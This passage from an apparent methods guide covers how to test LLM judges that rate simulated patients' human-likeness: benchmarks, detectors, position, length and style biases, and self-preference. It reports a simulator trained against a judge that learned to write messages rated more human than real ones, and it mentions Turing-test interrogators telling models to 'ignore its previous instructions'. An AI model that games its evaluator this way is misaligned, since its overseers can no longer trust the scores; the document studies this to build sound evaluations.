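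But this persona was unusually good. Jones and Bergen picked it after trying five prompts and seven models, and an ordinary simulator can be much easier to detect. In *TRACER* (2026), a study of simulated chatbot users, people saw a real and a simulated conversation based on the same user profile. They identified the real one in over 98% of cases when a general-purpose model played the user, and in 49.5% when a small model trained to simulate users did. A judge's accuracy therefore means little unless we know which simulator it was tested on.

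Accuracy also depends on which model is the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, small models a team might pick to save money, scored between 45% and 55%. Longer reasoning gave no consistent benefit. It didn't change Opus 4.6's score, and it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 63% to 58%. Newer generations did better, with Anthropic's Opus rising from 60% in version 4.1 to 78% in version 4.6. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, so these scores are best read as a lower bound on what a current judge could score on the same pairs. A team can test its own judge by downloading the unlabeled pairs from roc-hci's *Turing Test Judge Benchmark* and submitting the judge's answers to a public leaderboard.

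A high score there might not carry over to a new simulator. The AI speakers are GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Llama 3.1 and ELIZA, and the best judges were released after all of them. Hager and colleagues point out that these judges may have learned from their training data what the older models sound like. Jones and Bergen also published their transcripts, so a judge could have seen the answers, although a judge that had memorized them would probably score well above 59% on the persona pairs.

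The conversations also differ from a patient's chat with a health bot. The interrogators were trying to expose a machine, sometimes by typing nonsense or telling it to ignore its previous instructions, so the answers can contain evidence that an ordinary conversation would not. But a patient describing symptoms has to write longer and more personal messages than "in n out", which gives a simulator more chances to make a revealing mistake.

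### Statistical detectors

GPTZero, a commercial detector, was the best judge in the benchmark, at 89.4%. Hager and colleagues group it with methods that measure how predictable a text is. A language model writes by choosing likely next words, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's, even when it is full of slang. That may be why the persona barely affected GPTZero.

GPTZero did poorly on ELIZA, identifying it in only 59% of pairs, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified it every time. ELIZA doesn't generate text the way a language model does, so its text lacks the pattern that GPTZero detects. Without the 61 ELIZA pairs, GPTZero's accuracy is about 93%, which is the more relevant number for a team whose simulators are all language models.

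Not every statistical detector works this well. DetectGPT, which makes small changes to a text and measures how much less probable it becomes, scored 46%. In the 2024 study by Rathi and colleagues, a detector based on the same idea and using the same small scoring model reached 69% on older AI speakers. That figure was somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same transcripts they scored.

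GPTZero's 89.4% accuracy also depends on comparing conversations in pairs. When it had to label single conversations, its accuracy was 77.4%. Most of this difference can be explained by the change of task, even if the detector is equally good in both. Suppose a detector's scores for people and for machines form two bell curves of equal width, and the best cut-off between them gives 77.4% accuracy. The centers of the curves are then about 1.5 standard deviations apart, and using the scores to tell which member of a random person-machine pair is the person would be right about 86% of the time. A developer who wants to accept or reject individual simulated patients should therefore expect more mistakes than a pairwise result suggests.

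A detector also has a narrower use than an LLM judge. It can show that a language model probably wrote the patient's lines, but not that real patients forget to mention their other medicines. It would probably also flag a real patient's question if a chatbot had drafted it.

### When people are fooled

On the persona pairs, the interrogators were right 40% of the time. A judge that always agreed with them would also be right 40% of the time, and a judge that was always right would agree with them on only 40% of pairs. More generally, if people are right on a share *p* of pairs and the judge on a share *q*, then

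agreement ≤ 1 − |p − q|

because the judge and the people must differ on at least as many pairs as separate their scores. A team that required 90% agreement with these interrogators would rule out every judge with an accuracy above 50%.

The methods in the previous section can reject a judge for being too accurate, because human readers make many of the same mistakes as one another. In the 2025 study, Rathi and colleagues found a kappa of 0.54 among people who read the same transcripts, even though those people were right only 60% of the time. A judge that avoided the shared mistakes would agree with human raters less than they agree with each other.

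In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2025) got opposite results for Blenderbot, an older chatbot, from people and from a simple classifier. Of the models tested in conversation, it was the hardest for people to detect but the easiest for the classifier, which was trained on numerical representations of single sentences.

So a team has to choose its criterion before it collects any ratings. A game studio that wants believable characters cares about what players perceive, so a judge that flagged characters as simulated when players found them believable would be useless to it. The health chatbot's developer wants simulated patients who behave like real ones. If a judge can tell the two apart but nurses can't, the difference may be trivial, such as the use of commas, or it may be important, such as simulated patients never changing the subject. The developer has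 to look at the transcripts to find out which.

### Running the test on one's own simulator

The developer can pair each of the 300 pilot conversations with a simulated one about the same type of complaint, held with the same version of the chatbot. The developer must then remove anything that reveals the source without reflecting how patients behave, such as timestamps or a fixed length of ten messages caused by a software limit in the simulator. The judge should be told that exactly one patient is real and asked which one, because asking "Which seems more human?" may lead it to report an impression instead.

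*SimulatorArena* (2025), a benchmark of simulated users, shows the judge each pair in both orders and asks for a confidence score each time. If the judge picks the same position both times, its two answers conflict, and the more confident one counts.

Some papers report only how far the judge's accuracy is from 50%, so readers can't tell whether it recognized the real users or mistook the simulated ones for them. *MIMESIS* (2026), a study of trained user simulators, gives a distance of 38.7 points for its best simulator and 42.3 for Claude Opus 5. A distance of 38.7 could mean that the judge was right 88.7% of the time or 11.3% of the time. Either way, the simulated users differed detectably from the real ones. The simulators ranked differently on similarity of style, where the large general-purpose models did better.

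A result near 50% also needs a control, such as ELIZA in Jones and Bergen's study. The developer could use a crude simulator, such as one that pastes symptoms from a medical encyclopedia. If the judge can't spot that one, its failure to spot the simulator being tested isn't evidence that the simulator is realistic.

Sample size matters more here than in most comparisons, because the developer hopes to find no difference, and a small study rarely finds one. *SWE-Together* (2026), which simulates programmers working with coding agents, had four people compare real and simulated users. They mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments, with a 95% interval of 40.5% to 51.6%, and the paper concludes that the two are generally indistinguishable. But the interval also allows for people being right up to 59.5% of the time. It is probably too narrow, because it treats the judgments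 as independent when they cover 156 pairs from only 52 tasks. A margin of 5 points requires nearly 400 independent pairs, and the 300 pilot conversations would give a margin of about 6 points.

Later work found a flaw in that simulator that the comparison had not revealed. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) ran it with new coding agents that departed from the recorded sessions. In 96% of these replays, the simulator at least once passively accepted the agent's work or just told it to continue. The exact figure is uncertain because a language model did the labeling and Kim and colleagues chose the model that ran the simulator. Still, simulated users can pass for real ones in one set of conversations and behave quite differently when the agent does something new.

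A stricter test is to train a classifier on the simulator's own output. *DIAL* (2025) does this with 1,600 sessions for training and 400 for testing, and notes that people's accuracy also depends on how well they know a simulator's quirks. A classifier can learn those quirks, but they may not help it recognize a different simulator. In Zhang and colleagues' conversation task, classifiers did slightly worse than people on AI models missing from the classifiers' training data, although the classifiers saw only single sentences. The developer would have to retrain the classifier after every major change to the simulator, and 300 real conversations may be too few to do that well.

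The judge also stops being a fair test once the simulator has trained against it. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a simulator whenever an LLM judge mistook its message for the real user's. In early experiments, the simulator learned to write messages that the judge rated as clearly more human than the real ones. The researchers then capped the reward, so that a message earned nothing extra for seeming more human than the real one, and used a different model to judge the final evaluation. They also had 360 people compare messages, and these people still picked the simulator's message over the real user's in 57% of chat comparisons.

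## Testing which features of a transcript move the score

Training a simulator against a judge gradually favors the features of a text that raise the score. A developer can identify these features more directly by changing one thing in a transcript and having the judge score it again. If correcting only the spelling in a real patient's transcript lowers its score, the judge is responding to spelling.

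### What a judge should ignore and what it should notice

A valid judge has to pass two tests. Its verdict should stay the same after an edit that leaves human-likeness alone, and it should change after an edit that damages human-likeness. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn the two tests into two rates:

S = share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same

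R = share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes

S measures stability and R measures responsiveness. A perfect judge would score 1 on both. A judge that calls every transcript human-like has S = 1 and R = 0, and a judge that reverses its verdict whenever anything changes has S = 0 and R = 1. The average of S and R is 0.5 for both of these useless judges, so a team has to report the two rates separately.

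Most research on judge bias measures only S, but *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) also included edits that reverse an answer's meaning and checked whether the judge reversed its decision. Chen and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they write that they know of no earlier work that measured R for judges. Their newer study adds a direct comparison of S and R, with people deciding which edits matter.

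Whether an edit is relevant depends on what "human-like" means. In *TRACER*, the study of simulated chatbot users, 94–99% of the outputs from three of the simulators looked non-human partly because they had no typos, fillers or unfinished sentences. Correcting a patient's typos is therefore relevant if the developer wants to measure what readers perceive, and the score should fall as much as readers' ratings do. If the question is whether a real patient could have written the lines, the score should hardly change, because many real patients spell well.

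### How judges did on scientific claims

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Their relevant edits either widened a claim (for example, from one river basin to all basins) or made it more certain (from "may improve" to "improves"). The irrelevant edits changed the formatting, formality or order of clauses. Three people labeled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited, and the researchers kept the 246 relevant and 96 irrelevant edits that at least two of the three judged to have the intended effect.

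Seven judges then graded the sentences. The researchers set each judge's cut-off so that the judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the irrelevant edits. At those cut-offs, the average S was 0.945 and the average R was 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. The 0.319 slightly overstates how well they detected those changes, because they also changed their verdict after 5.5% of the irrelevant edits.

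Detection rates varied widely around the average, both between judges and between types of edit. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 56% of the relevant edits and Llama 4 Scout 9%. Judges detected a stronger quantifier, such as "all" in place of "some", 44.5% of the time, but a missing "may" or "suggests" only 21% of the time. They seem to respond more readily to a word that is present than to one that is missing. That would be a problem when judging simulated patients, which are recognizable partly by their lack of typos, fillers and unfinished sentences.

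The result does not transfer directly to human-likeness. The paper refers to four domains but doesn't name them, and every edit it describes is to a scientific sentence. All seven judges are also small or inexpensive models, so a flagship model might do much better. Human-likeness could be easier to judge, because a shuffled conversation has something wrong in almost every line, while deleting one "may" is a tiny change. It could also be harder, because a transcript contains no reference for how a real patient would have behaved. A judge of scientific claims can compare the sentence with the evidence. For these reasons, 0.319 is not a forecast for a human-likeness judge. But in either setting, a team can't infer R from a high S and has to measure both on its own material.

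Chen and colleagues also ran into two problems that anyone who builds such a test will probably face. First, they asked a language model to lengthen sentences without changing the claim, but it added phrases such as "as is well known", which do claim something. In a first batch of 46 padded sentences, people saw a real change in 67%. A filter for such phrases cut this to 11%, but the raters still disagreed about the padded sentences, and the researchers dropped both of their length edits. Second, in an early version of the study, a model had to confirm that each edit strengthened the claim, and it rejected all 12 edits that had made a claim more certain. A test set filtered in this way contains only the changes that models already notice, so people have to check the edits.

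### Position, length and ties

*Position bias* is a tendency to favor a transcript because of where it appears. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then had language models judge the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 made the same choice both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. When the order changed a model's choice, the model usually favored the answer shown first. The test was hard because even people sometimes couldn't tell the two answers apart.

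The best current judges have nearly lost their position bias. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) counted how many verdicts change when two answers swap places, and subtracted the number that change when the judge gets the same prompt again. The difference was 37 and 21 per 100 verdicts for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 for five models from 2026. The study also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much. All eight still had a position bias, of up to 24 per 100 verdicts.

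In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found a similar spread among 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias, while Gemini 2.5 Flash picked one of the two positions 62.5% of the time and Qwen 3 8B 69%. When the order was swapped, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of the pairs in an easier benchmark and 17% in a harder one. A real patient and a well-simulated one make a hard pair, so a low figure on a general benchmark doesn't show that a judge will be as consistent when it judges realism.

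*Verbosity bias* originally meant a preference for longer answers regardless of content. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

Current judges often make the opposite mistake and penalize longer answers. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five 2026 models chose the other answer often enough to count as biased. The direction of the bias also depends on the model. *Judging the Judges* (the 2026 paper on bias mitigation, not the other paper with that title) found that Llama and some other judges favored padded answers, Claude favored shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral.

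Norman and colleagues report a correlation of less than 0.011 between length and verdict for all 21 judges. That is surprisingly low, because Chen and colleagues could predict 67% of the human votes in the same benchmark from surface features such as length. Padding an answer is a better test, because a correlation over ordinary answers can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the added content.

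A human-likeness judge is more likely to reward short messages than long ones, sometimes because it is instructed to. Jeong and colleagues, whose judge rates messages partly on brevity, validated it by hiding the last user message in 998 real conversations and having GPT-5 reconstruct it from the preceding messages. The real messages averaged 4.07 out of 5 and the reconstructions 2.94. The judge can tell the two groups apart, but counting words might have done so too. Human raters also gave higher scores as the researchers made the messages more user-like in style, so comparing their scores with the judge's wouldn't reveal whether both reward brevity.

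*Tie aversion* is a tendency to name a winner when there isn't one. The 2023 judges did not have it in its simplest form, because they always declared a tie between two identical answers. Later results point in both directions:

- *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 3,662 pairs of responses that had received equal absolute scores although one was better. Asked to compare them directly, the judge named a winner in 97.9% of pairs and was right in 78.5%, so its reluctance to declare a tie was mostly useful.
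- In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared search results of different relevance and declared ties in roughly 24% to 45% of cases, far too many.
- People who compare chatbots declare a tie in 11.4% of cases for the median pair of models and 21.1% when the models are close, according to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026).

A tie rate is therefore hard to interpret unless we know that the two transcripts are equally real. For the health chatbot, we can use pairs of transcripts from real patients with the same complaint. If a judge is allowed to declare a tie but almost never does on these pairs, it is biased against ties, and its narrow wins for real or simulated patients are weak evidence of a difference.

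### Preference for assistant-like style

Tone can have a larger effect than order or length. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better of two answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. Tone also swayed the 2026 LLM judges no less than the older ones. Some of this effect may be fair, because an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to judgments that stand in for a person's perception, which may depend even more on tone and style. A judge that marked frightened patients down for their tone would seriously undermine the health chatbot's test.

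*Assistant-style preference* is a tendency to favor text that is calm, complete and well organized, the way a chatbot writes. *Style over Substance* (Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, 2026) found it in judges of simulated group conversations among characters with different personalities. Such conversations are hard to evaluate because the speakers take turns irregularly and have no fixed task.

The kappa between the LLM judges and people was only about 0.11 to 0.17. If the two possible answers are equally common, that means they agreed 55% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Disagreement among people could explain kappas this low on its own only if people hardly agreed with each other at all. If the kappa between people were 0.30, a judge that perfectly followed whatever the raters had in common would still reach a kappa of about √0.30 ≈ 0.55 with a single rater. To limit such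 a judge to 0.17, the kappa between people would have to be about 0.03.

Samanta and colleagues used controlled ablations and stress tests to find out what influenced the judges, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash. The judges favored assistant-style utterances over natural dialogue and were insensitive to whether the speakers' exchanges were coherent. The researchers conclude that the judges classify style rather than evaluate the conversation.

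The judges did slightly more than classify style, because they noticed when a conversation drifted far off topic. They evidently took the topic into account but gave little weight to how the speakers responded to one another. In Chen and colleagues' terms, a judge's R can be higher for one kind of damage than for another, so a team has to test each kind separately.

This seems to conflict with *Inverse Turing Bench*, where Claude Opus 4.6 picked out the human speaker in 96% of pairs when the AI had no persona and probably wrote much like an assistant. The difference may come from the question the judge was asked. A judge asked which speaker is human can use assistant-like style as evidence of a machine, while a judge asked which conversation is better may reward it. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different judges and different kinds of conversation. The developer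 can test it easily by giving the judge the same pairs with both questions and counting how often the answer changes.

### Five edits for the health chatbot

The developer wants to know whether a patient's lines could pass for a real patient's. Five edits test the judge on this question:

| Edit | How to make it | Expected result | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order | Show each pair of transcripts in both orders | The judge picks the same patient | It responds to position |
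| Pad the length | Repeat what the patient has already said in other words, with no new facts | Almost no change | If the score falls, the judge is measuring brevity and will reject patients who ramble. If it rises, the judge rewards thoroughness |
| Remove typos | Correct spelling, capitals and punctuation, and leave the words alone | Little change | The developer could raise the score by adding typos |
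| Shuffle the turns | Put the patient's messages in random order and leave the chatbot's replies in place | A clear fall | The judge reads the sentences but not the conversation |
| Make the patient implausibly cooperative | The patient volunteers every medicine and dose, answers every question in full and accepts all advice | A clear fall | The judge will pass simulated patients who make the chatbot's job too easy |

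The first edit applies only to pairwise verdicts. For the other four edits, the developer should start with real pilot conversations that the judge scored highly, because their scores have room to fall and the edit is the only reason they would look less real. For the shuffle, each conversation should have at least three patient messages.

The fifth edit matters most for safety. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish real users from a standard simulated user using 19 behavioral features. The most useful features described style and pacing, such as how often a user sends a short message. A judge could likewise reject overly cooperative patients only because they write more, and it would then accept them once the developer shortened their messages. The edited patient should therefore use about as many words as the original and make the same kinds of typos.

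A language model can write the cooperative version, but it will probably also make the patient sound more like a chatbot, which could lower the score by itself. To check this, the developer can have the same model rewrite the same messages without making the patient more cooperative. If both versions lose a point, the drop came from the rewriting and not the cooperation. Simple programs can make the other edits without this problem. *BabelJudge* (2026), for example, shuffles sentences and pads a text by repeating some of them, without using a language model. Repetition can look odd in a patient's message, though, so a few nurses should confirm that the patients with padded messages still seem real and that those with shuffled messages don't.

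The judge will also change some verdicts when the transcript hasn't changed, so the developer needs to send the unedited transcripts twice to measure how often this happens. Suppose the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on 100 transcripts, and 8 verdicts change on the second unedited run, 11 after padding and 30 after shuffling. Subtracting the 8 leaves about 3 changes due to padding and 22 due to shuffling, with standard errors of roughly 4 and 5. Padding may therefore have no effect, while the effect of shuffling is too large to attribute to chance. The judge still did poorly on the shuffled transcripts, because it gave 70 of the 100 broken conversations the same verdict as before.

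In pairwise comparisons, an edit's effect on the judge's accuracy depends on which transcript is edited. If the judge dislikes long messages, padding only the simulated patients' messages will make it reject them more often and seem more accurate, while padding only the real patients' messages will cause errors. Lukassen and colleagues saw this effect with invented citations, which typed decision models distrusted. The median model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer had the citation and fell to 41% when the better answer had it. A developer can reveal such a bias by padding the real patient's messages in half the pairs and the simulated patient's in the other half.

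### What repeats and panels remove

Averaging repeated verdicts from the same judge removes only its random errors. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but it also had the strongest position bias. Averaging ten of its verdicts on the same pair in the same order would leave that bias in place.

Showing each pair in both orders cancels position bias in the win rate. Zheng and colleagues also counted a win only if the judge picked the same answer both times, and a tie otherwise. But in *Judging the Judges*, a paper on bias mitigation, swapping positions lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on a set of deliberately misleading pairs, perhaps because correct but hesitant verdicts became ties. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) recommends interpreting a tie to mean that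 the correction worked if the two texts are equivalent, but that the judge no longer detects a real difference if one is moderately better. The health chatbot's developer can count ties separately for pairs of real patients and for pairs of a real patient and a crude simulation.

A panel of different models is a more promising remedy, but it helps less than its size suggests. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of ρ, then k judges are worth

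k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391, so its nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. With this correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth less than 2.6. On 51 of the 1,000 items, all nine judges were wrong, although independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) got a better but still modest result, with ten judges worth 3.51. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

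Pooling the verdicts of several judges can also work less well than using a single good judge. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a paper on advertising in chatbot replies, a majority vote of eight judges predicted people's choices less well than one small model trained on human preferences.

None of these studies tested judgments of human-likeness, so the exact numbers will differ. A panel of judges reduces only the biases that its members don't share. Judges that favor long messages partly offset judges that favor short ones. A preference for assistant-like style probably won't cancel out, because Samanta and colleagues found it in judges from both OpenAI and Google. Lukassen and colleagues also found that typed decision models and the 2026 LLM judges changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. A developer who uses a panel should therefore test whether the five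 edits change its combined verdict as well as each judge's.

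## Testing whether the judge favors its own model family

The five edits change what a transcript contains, but a judge's score may also depend on which model wrote the transcript. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own output higher than the quality warrants. *Family preference* is the same tendency toward the output of other models from the judge's developer or model series. If the health chatbot's developer uses Claude to judge a Claude simulator against a GPT simulator, either bias could determine which simulator scores higher.

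### One developer in three roles

Simulations are especially exposed to this problem because one company's models can fill every role, including the judge's. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, simulated customer complaints with GPT-5 as the customer, as one of the seven service agents under test and as the main judge. To check for bias, they had four judges score the same conversations, put the scores on a common scale and compared each judge with the other three. Every judge was most generous to its own model, scoring it between 0.09 (GPT-5) and 0.27 (Llama 3.3 70B) standard deviations higher than the other judges did. GPT-5 did not favor other OpenAI models, though. It scored GPT-4o only 0.03 higher than the other judges did, which could be chance, and GPT-4o mini 0.12 lower. The ranking of the agents stayed broadly the same whichever model judged.

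*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) found a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customers, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the main judge of 25 agents from six providers. On a 7-point scale, Opus generally gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and the difference was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for the others. The two judges still ranked the agents almost identically, with a correlation of 0.92, but 0.75 points can easily decide whether an agent passes a fixed cut-off. With only two judges, the comparison can't show whether Opus was too generous to Claude agents or GPT-5.5 was too hard on them.

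Both studies scored how well the agent served the customer, not how human the customer looked. The evidence on human-likeness is only suggestive, and it conflicts. In MirrorBench, OpenAI's judges rated a GPT-4o simulator as more human than real users, while judges from Anthropic and Google did not. But when Jeong and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini to score imitations written by GPT-5, it rated the imitations well below real users' messages. GPT-5 Mini might have rated another company's imitations even lower, but they did not test that.

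### Two explanations from 2024

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. "Recognize" here means only that a model can pick out its own text, not that it has a notion of itself. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarized news articles, then compared their own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries better, and the more a model improved, the more strongly it preferred them.

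Panickssery and colleagues also labeled the summaries with their sources. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference when the researchers swapped the labels. This suggests that knowing the author can influence a verdict, but the researchers acknowledge that the correlation they found between self-recognition and self-preference doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. When the models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 could recognize its own with any accuracy, and it rarely said that any summary was its own.

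Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered a simpler explanation, which is that judges favor text that seems familiar. They measured familiarity by *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Using human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, they first measured the bias:

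bias = (share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer when people prefer it) − (share where the judge picks the other answer when people prefer that one)

GPT-4's bias toward its own answers was 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.520. Most of the judges that could be examined favored low-perplexity answers more than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. Perplexities weren't available for GPT-4, so this explanation for the bias wasn't tested on the model with the largest bias.

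### The explanations disagree about human-likeness

If the question is which answer is better, recognition and familiarity both raise the score of the judge's own text. If the question is which patient is real, they can have opposite effects:

| What influences the judge | "Which answer is better?" | "Which patient is real?" |
|---|---|---|
| It recognizes its own text | Its own text scores higher | Its own text scores lower, because a machine wrote it |
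| It finds the text familiar | Its own text scores higher | Its own text scores higher, if the judge takes familiar text for natural text |

A human-likeness judge could therefore be biased against its own family. A developer who used Claude to compare a Claude simulator with a GPT simulator might choose the GPT simulator only because Claude was better at recognizing Claude's output than GPT's. *Inverse Turing Bench* can't show whether Claude has this bias, because none of its AI speakers was a Claude model.

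A preference for familiar text would also distort the judge's comparison of simulators with real patients. A frightened patient's message is probably harder to predict than anything a simulator writes, so the judge would score it lower, whichever company built the simulator. In Panickssery and colleagues' study, all three models preferred their own summaries most strongly when a person had written the alternative.

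A team can test the two explanations on its own transcripts. In a separate session, the team can ask the judge which of two transcripts it wrote, then check whether the ones it recognizes get lower human-likeness scores. If the judge is an open-weight model, the team can also compute each transcript's perplexity, which is lower for text more familiar to the judge, and check whether lower-perplexity transcripts score higher among those nurses find equally convincing.

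### How much is really self-preference?

A judge that can't solve a math problem may also be unable to tell a correct solution from a wrong one. It will then often vote for its own wrong answer, but it might vote just as often for anyone else's. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies counted much of this confusion as self-preference. Their control works like this:

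1. Take a question where the judge's own answer is worse than a reference model's answer. Known solutions establish this for math and code, and other language models decide it for open-ended tasks.
2. Show the judge both answers and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Find a third model whose answer to the same question is also worse than the reference answer.
4. Show the judge the third model's answer next to the same reference answer, and record the probability that it votes for the third model.
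5. Subtract the second probability from the first and average the differences over all such questions.

On math problems, for example, Qwen2.5-3B showed no sign of favoring itself. It voted for its own wrong answers 48.1% of the time, which alone would look like a strong bias, but it voted for other models' wrong answers 49.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time and for other models' 34.1%, a difference of 20 points, but this result is based on only 20 problems.

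Over 37,448 evaluation pairs, evaluator uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Accounting for it reduced some judges' bias by less than 50% and others' by more than 100%, meaning that the bias changed direction. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B still favored itself by 23 points. On the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues' study, GPT-4 showed the reverse bias, voting for its own worse summaries about 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' worse summaries. That result is less certain than the ones on math because GPT-5, another OpenAI model, decided which summaries were worse.

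The control is also a weak test of family preference. If the third model belongs to the judge's family, subtracting its result removes any preference the judge has for the whole family.

The health chatbot's developer can use the same subtraction. Suppose the judge mistakes simulated patients for real ones in 40% of pairs when its own model family simulates them and in 37% when another family does, and nurses find both sets equally convincing. Then sharing a family with the simulator accounts for at most about 3 percentage points of the judge's 40% error rate. The other 37 reflect how hard the simulated patients are to tell from real ones.

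### Telling the judge who wrote it

Chae, Kim and colleagues (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, 2026) separated authorship from writing style by having judges rate selections of sentences that no model had written. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences, 30 times, and then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. After the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the difference was 0.003 points.

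They then told the judges, truthfully or not, that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". The label changed the average score by 0.43 points, while the true author made almost no difference (0.02). All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "another language model" label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under the other.

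Chae and colleagues take the result without labels as evidence against familiarity, because each model had a recognizable pattern of choices that should have seemed familiar. This is a weak test, since every judge read the same 200 sentences and only the combinations differed. The effect of labels is better established. It also appeared when the judges rated research proposals, but there the "own" label raised novelty scores and lowered feasibility scores.

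When a judge rates human-likeness, a label identifying the text as model-written would give away the answer. A developer should therefore remove model names from transcripts, file names and the judge's instructions, and shouldn't ask a model to judge in the same session where it played the patient.

### Crossing judges with simulators

Suppose the developer builds two simulators from the same patient briefs, one on company A's model and one on company B's. Both talk to the same version of the chatbot. A judge from each company scores all the transcripts, and so do nurses. The table shows the share of simulated patients that each marked as human-like:

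| | Simulator A | Simulator B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Judge B | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| People | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The *interaction* is the difference between the two judges' gaps:

interaction = (0.80 − 0.65) − (0.70 − 0.75) = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20

An interaction of 0 would mean that the judges give the same score gap between the simulators, even if one judge is stricter. A positive interaction means that each judge scores its own company's simulator higher, relative to the other simulator, than the other judge does. A negative interaction would mean that each judge scores its own company's simulator relatively lower, as might happen if the judges recognized their own text.

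The 0.20 interaction doesn't show how much each judge favors its own simulator, so the developer needs the nurses' scores. Nurses put simulator A ahead by 0.05. Judge A puts it ahead by 0.15, so it favors its own simulator by 0.10. Judge B puts simulator B ahead by 0.05, while nurses put it behind by 0.05, so judge B also favors its own simulator by 0.10. If nurses had put simulator A ahead by 0.15, judge A would have no bias and the whole 0.20 would come from judge B.

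How much higher a judge scores its own simulator depends partly on how good that simulator is, so it doesn't reliably measure bias. Judge A would look three times as biased as judge B by this measure (0.15 against 0.05), although the two are equally biased. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem. Judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from all four in 9,312 judgments. Qwen appeared to favor its own family by 16 percentage points and Yi not at all, but these figures mostly reflected which family wrote better answers, with a correlation of 0.95.

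Awuni and colleagues instead compared the support each family's answers got from the judge in the same family with the support they got from the other three judges. By this measure, Qwen and Yi each favored their own family by 7.6 points, Gemma by 8.4 and Llama by 3.4, for an average of 6.7. Adjusting for people's preferences on a subset of the answers did not reduce the effect.

Their comparison works because each pairwise verdict divides one vote between two answers, so no judge can be more generous overall. With absolute scores, one judge can be more lenient than another. If judge B in the table gave both simulators 0.10 more, simulator A would get 0.80 from both judges, and judge A would appear unbiased. The interaction would still be 0.20, so it is the better measure for absolute scores.

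It also needs enough human ratings. With 300 transcripts per simulator, the interaction of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.05, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If nurses rate only 100 transcripts per simulator, the standard error of each judge's 0.10 is about 0.08, and the developer can't tell whether one judge or both are biased. (These figures treat all the scores as independent. The judges and nurses read many of the same transcripts, which usually makes the errors smaller.)

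### What a crossed design can't separate

A positive interaction can arise without recognition or familiarity. If company A's models happen to write short messages and its judge rates short messages higher, the judge will favor simulator A, but it would favor an equally terse simulator from company B just as much. The developer can check for this by adjusting both simulators to write messages of similar length and repeating the comparison.

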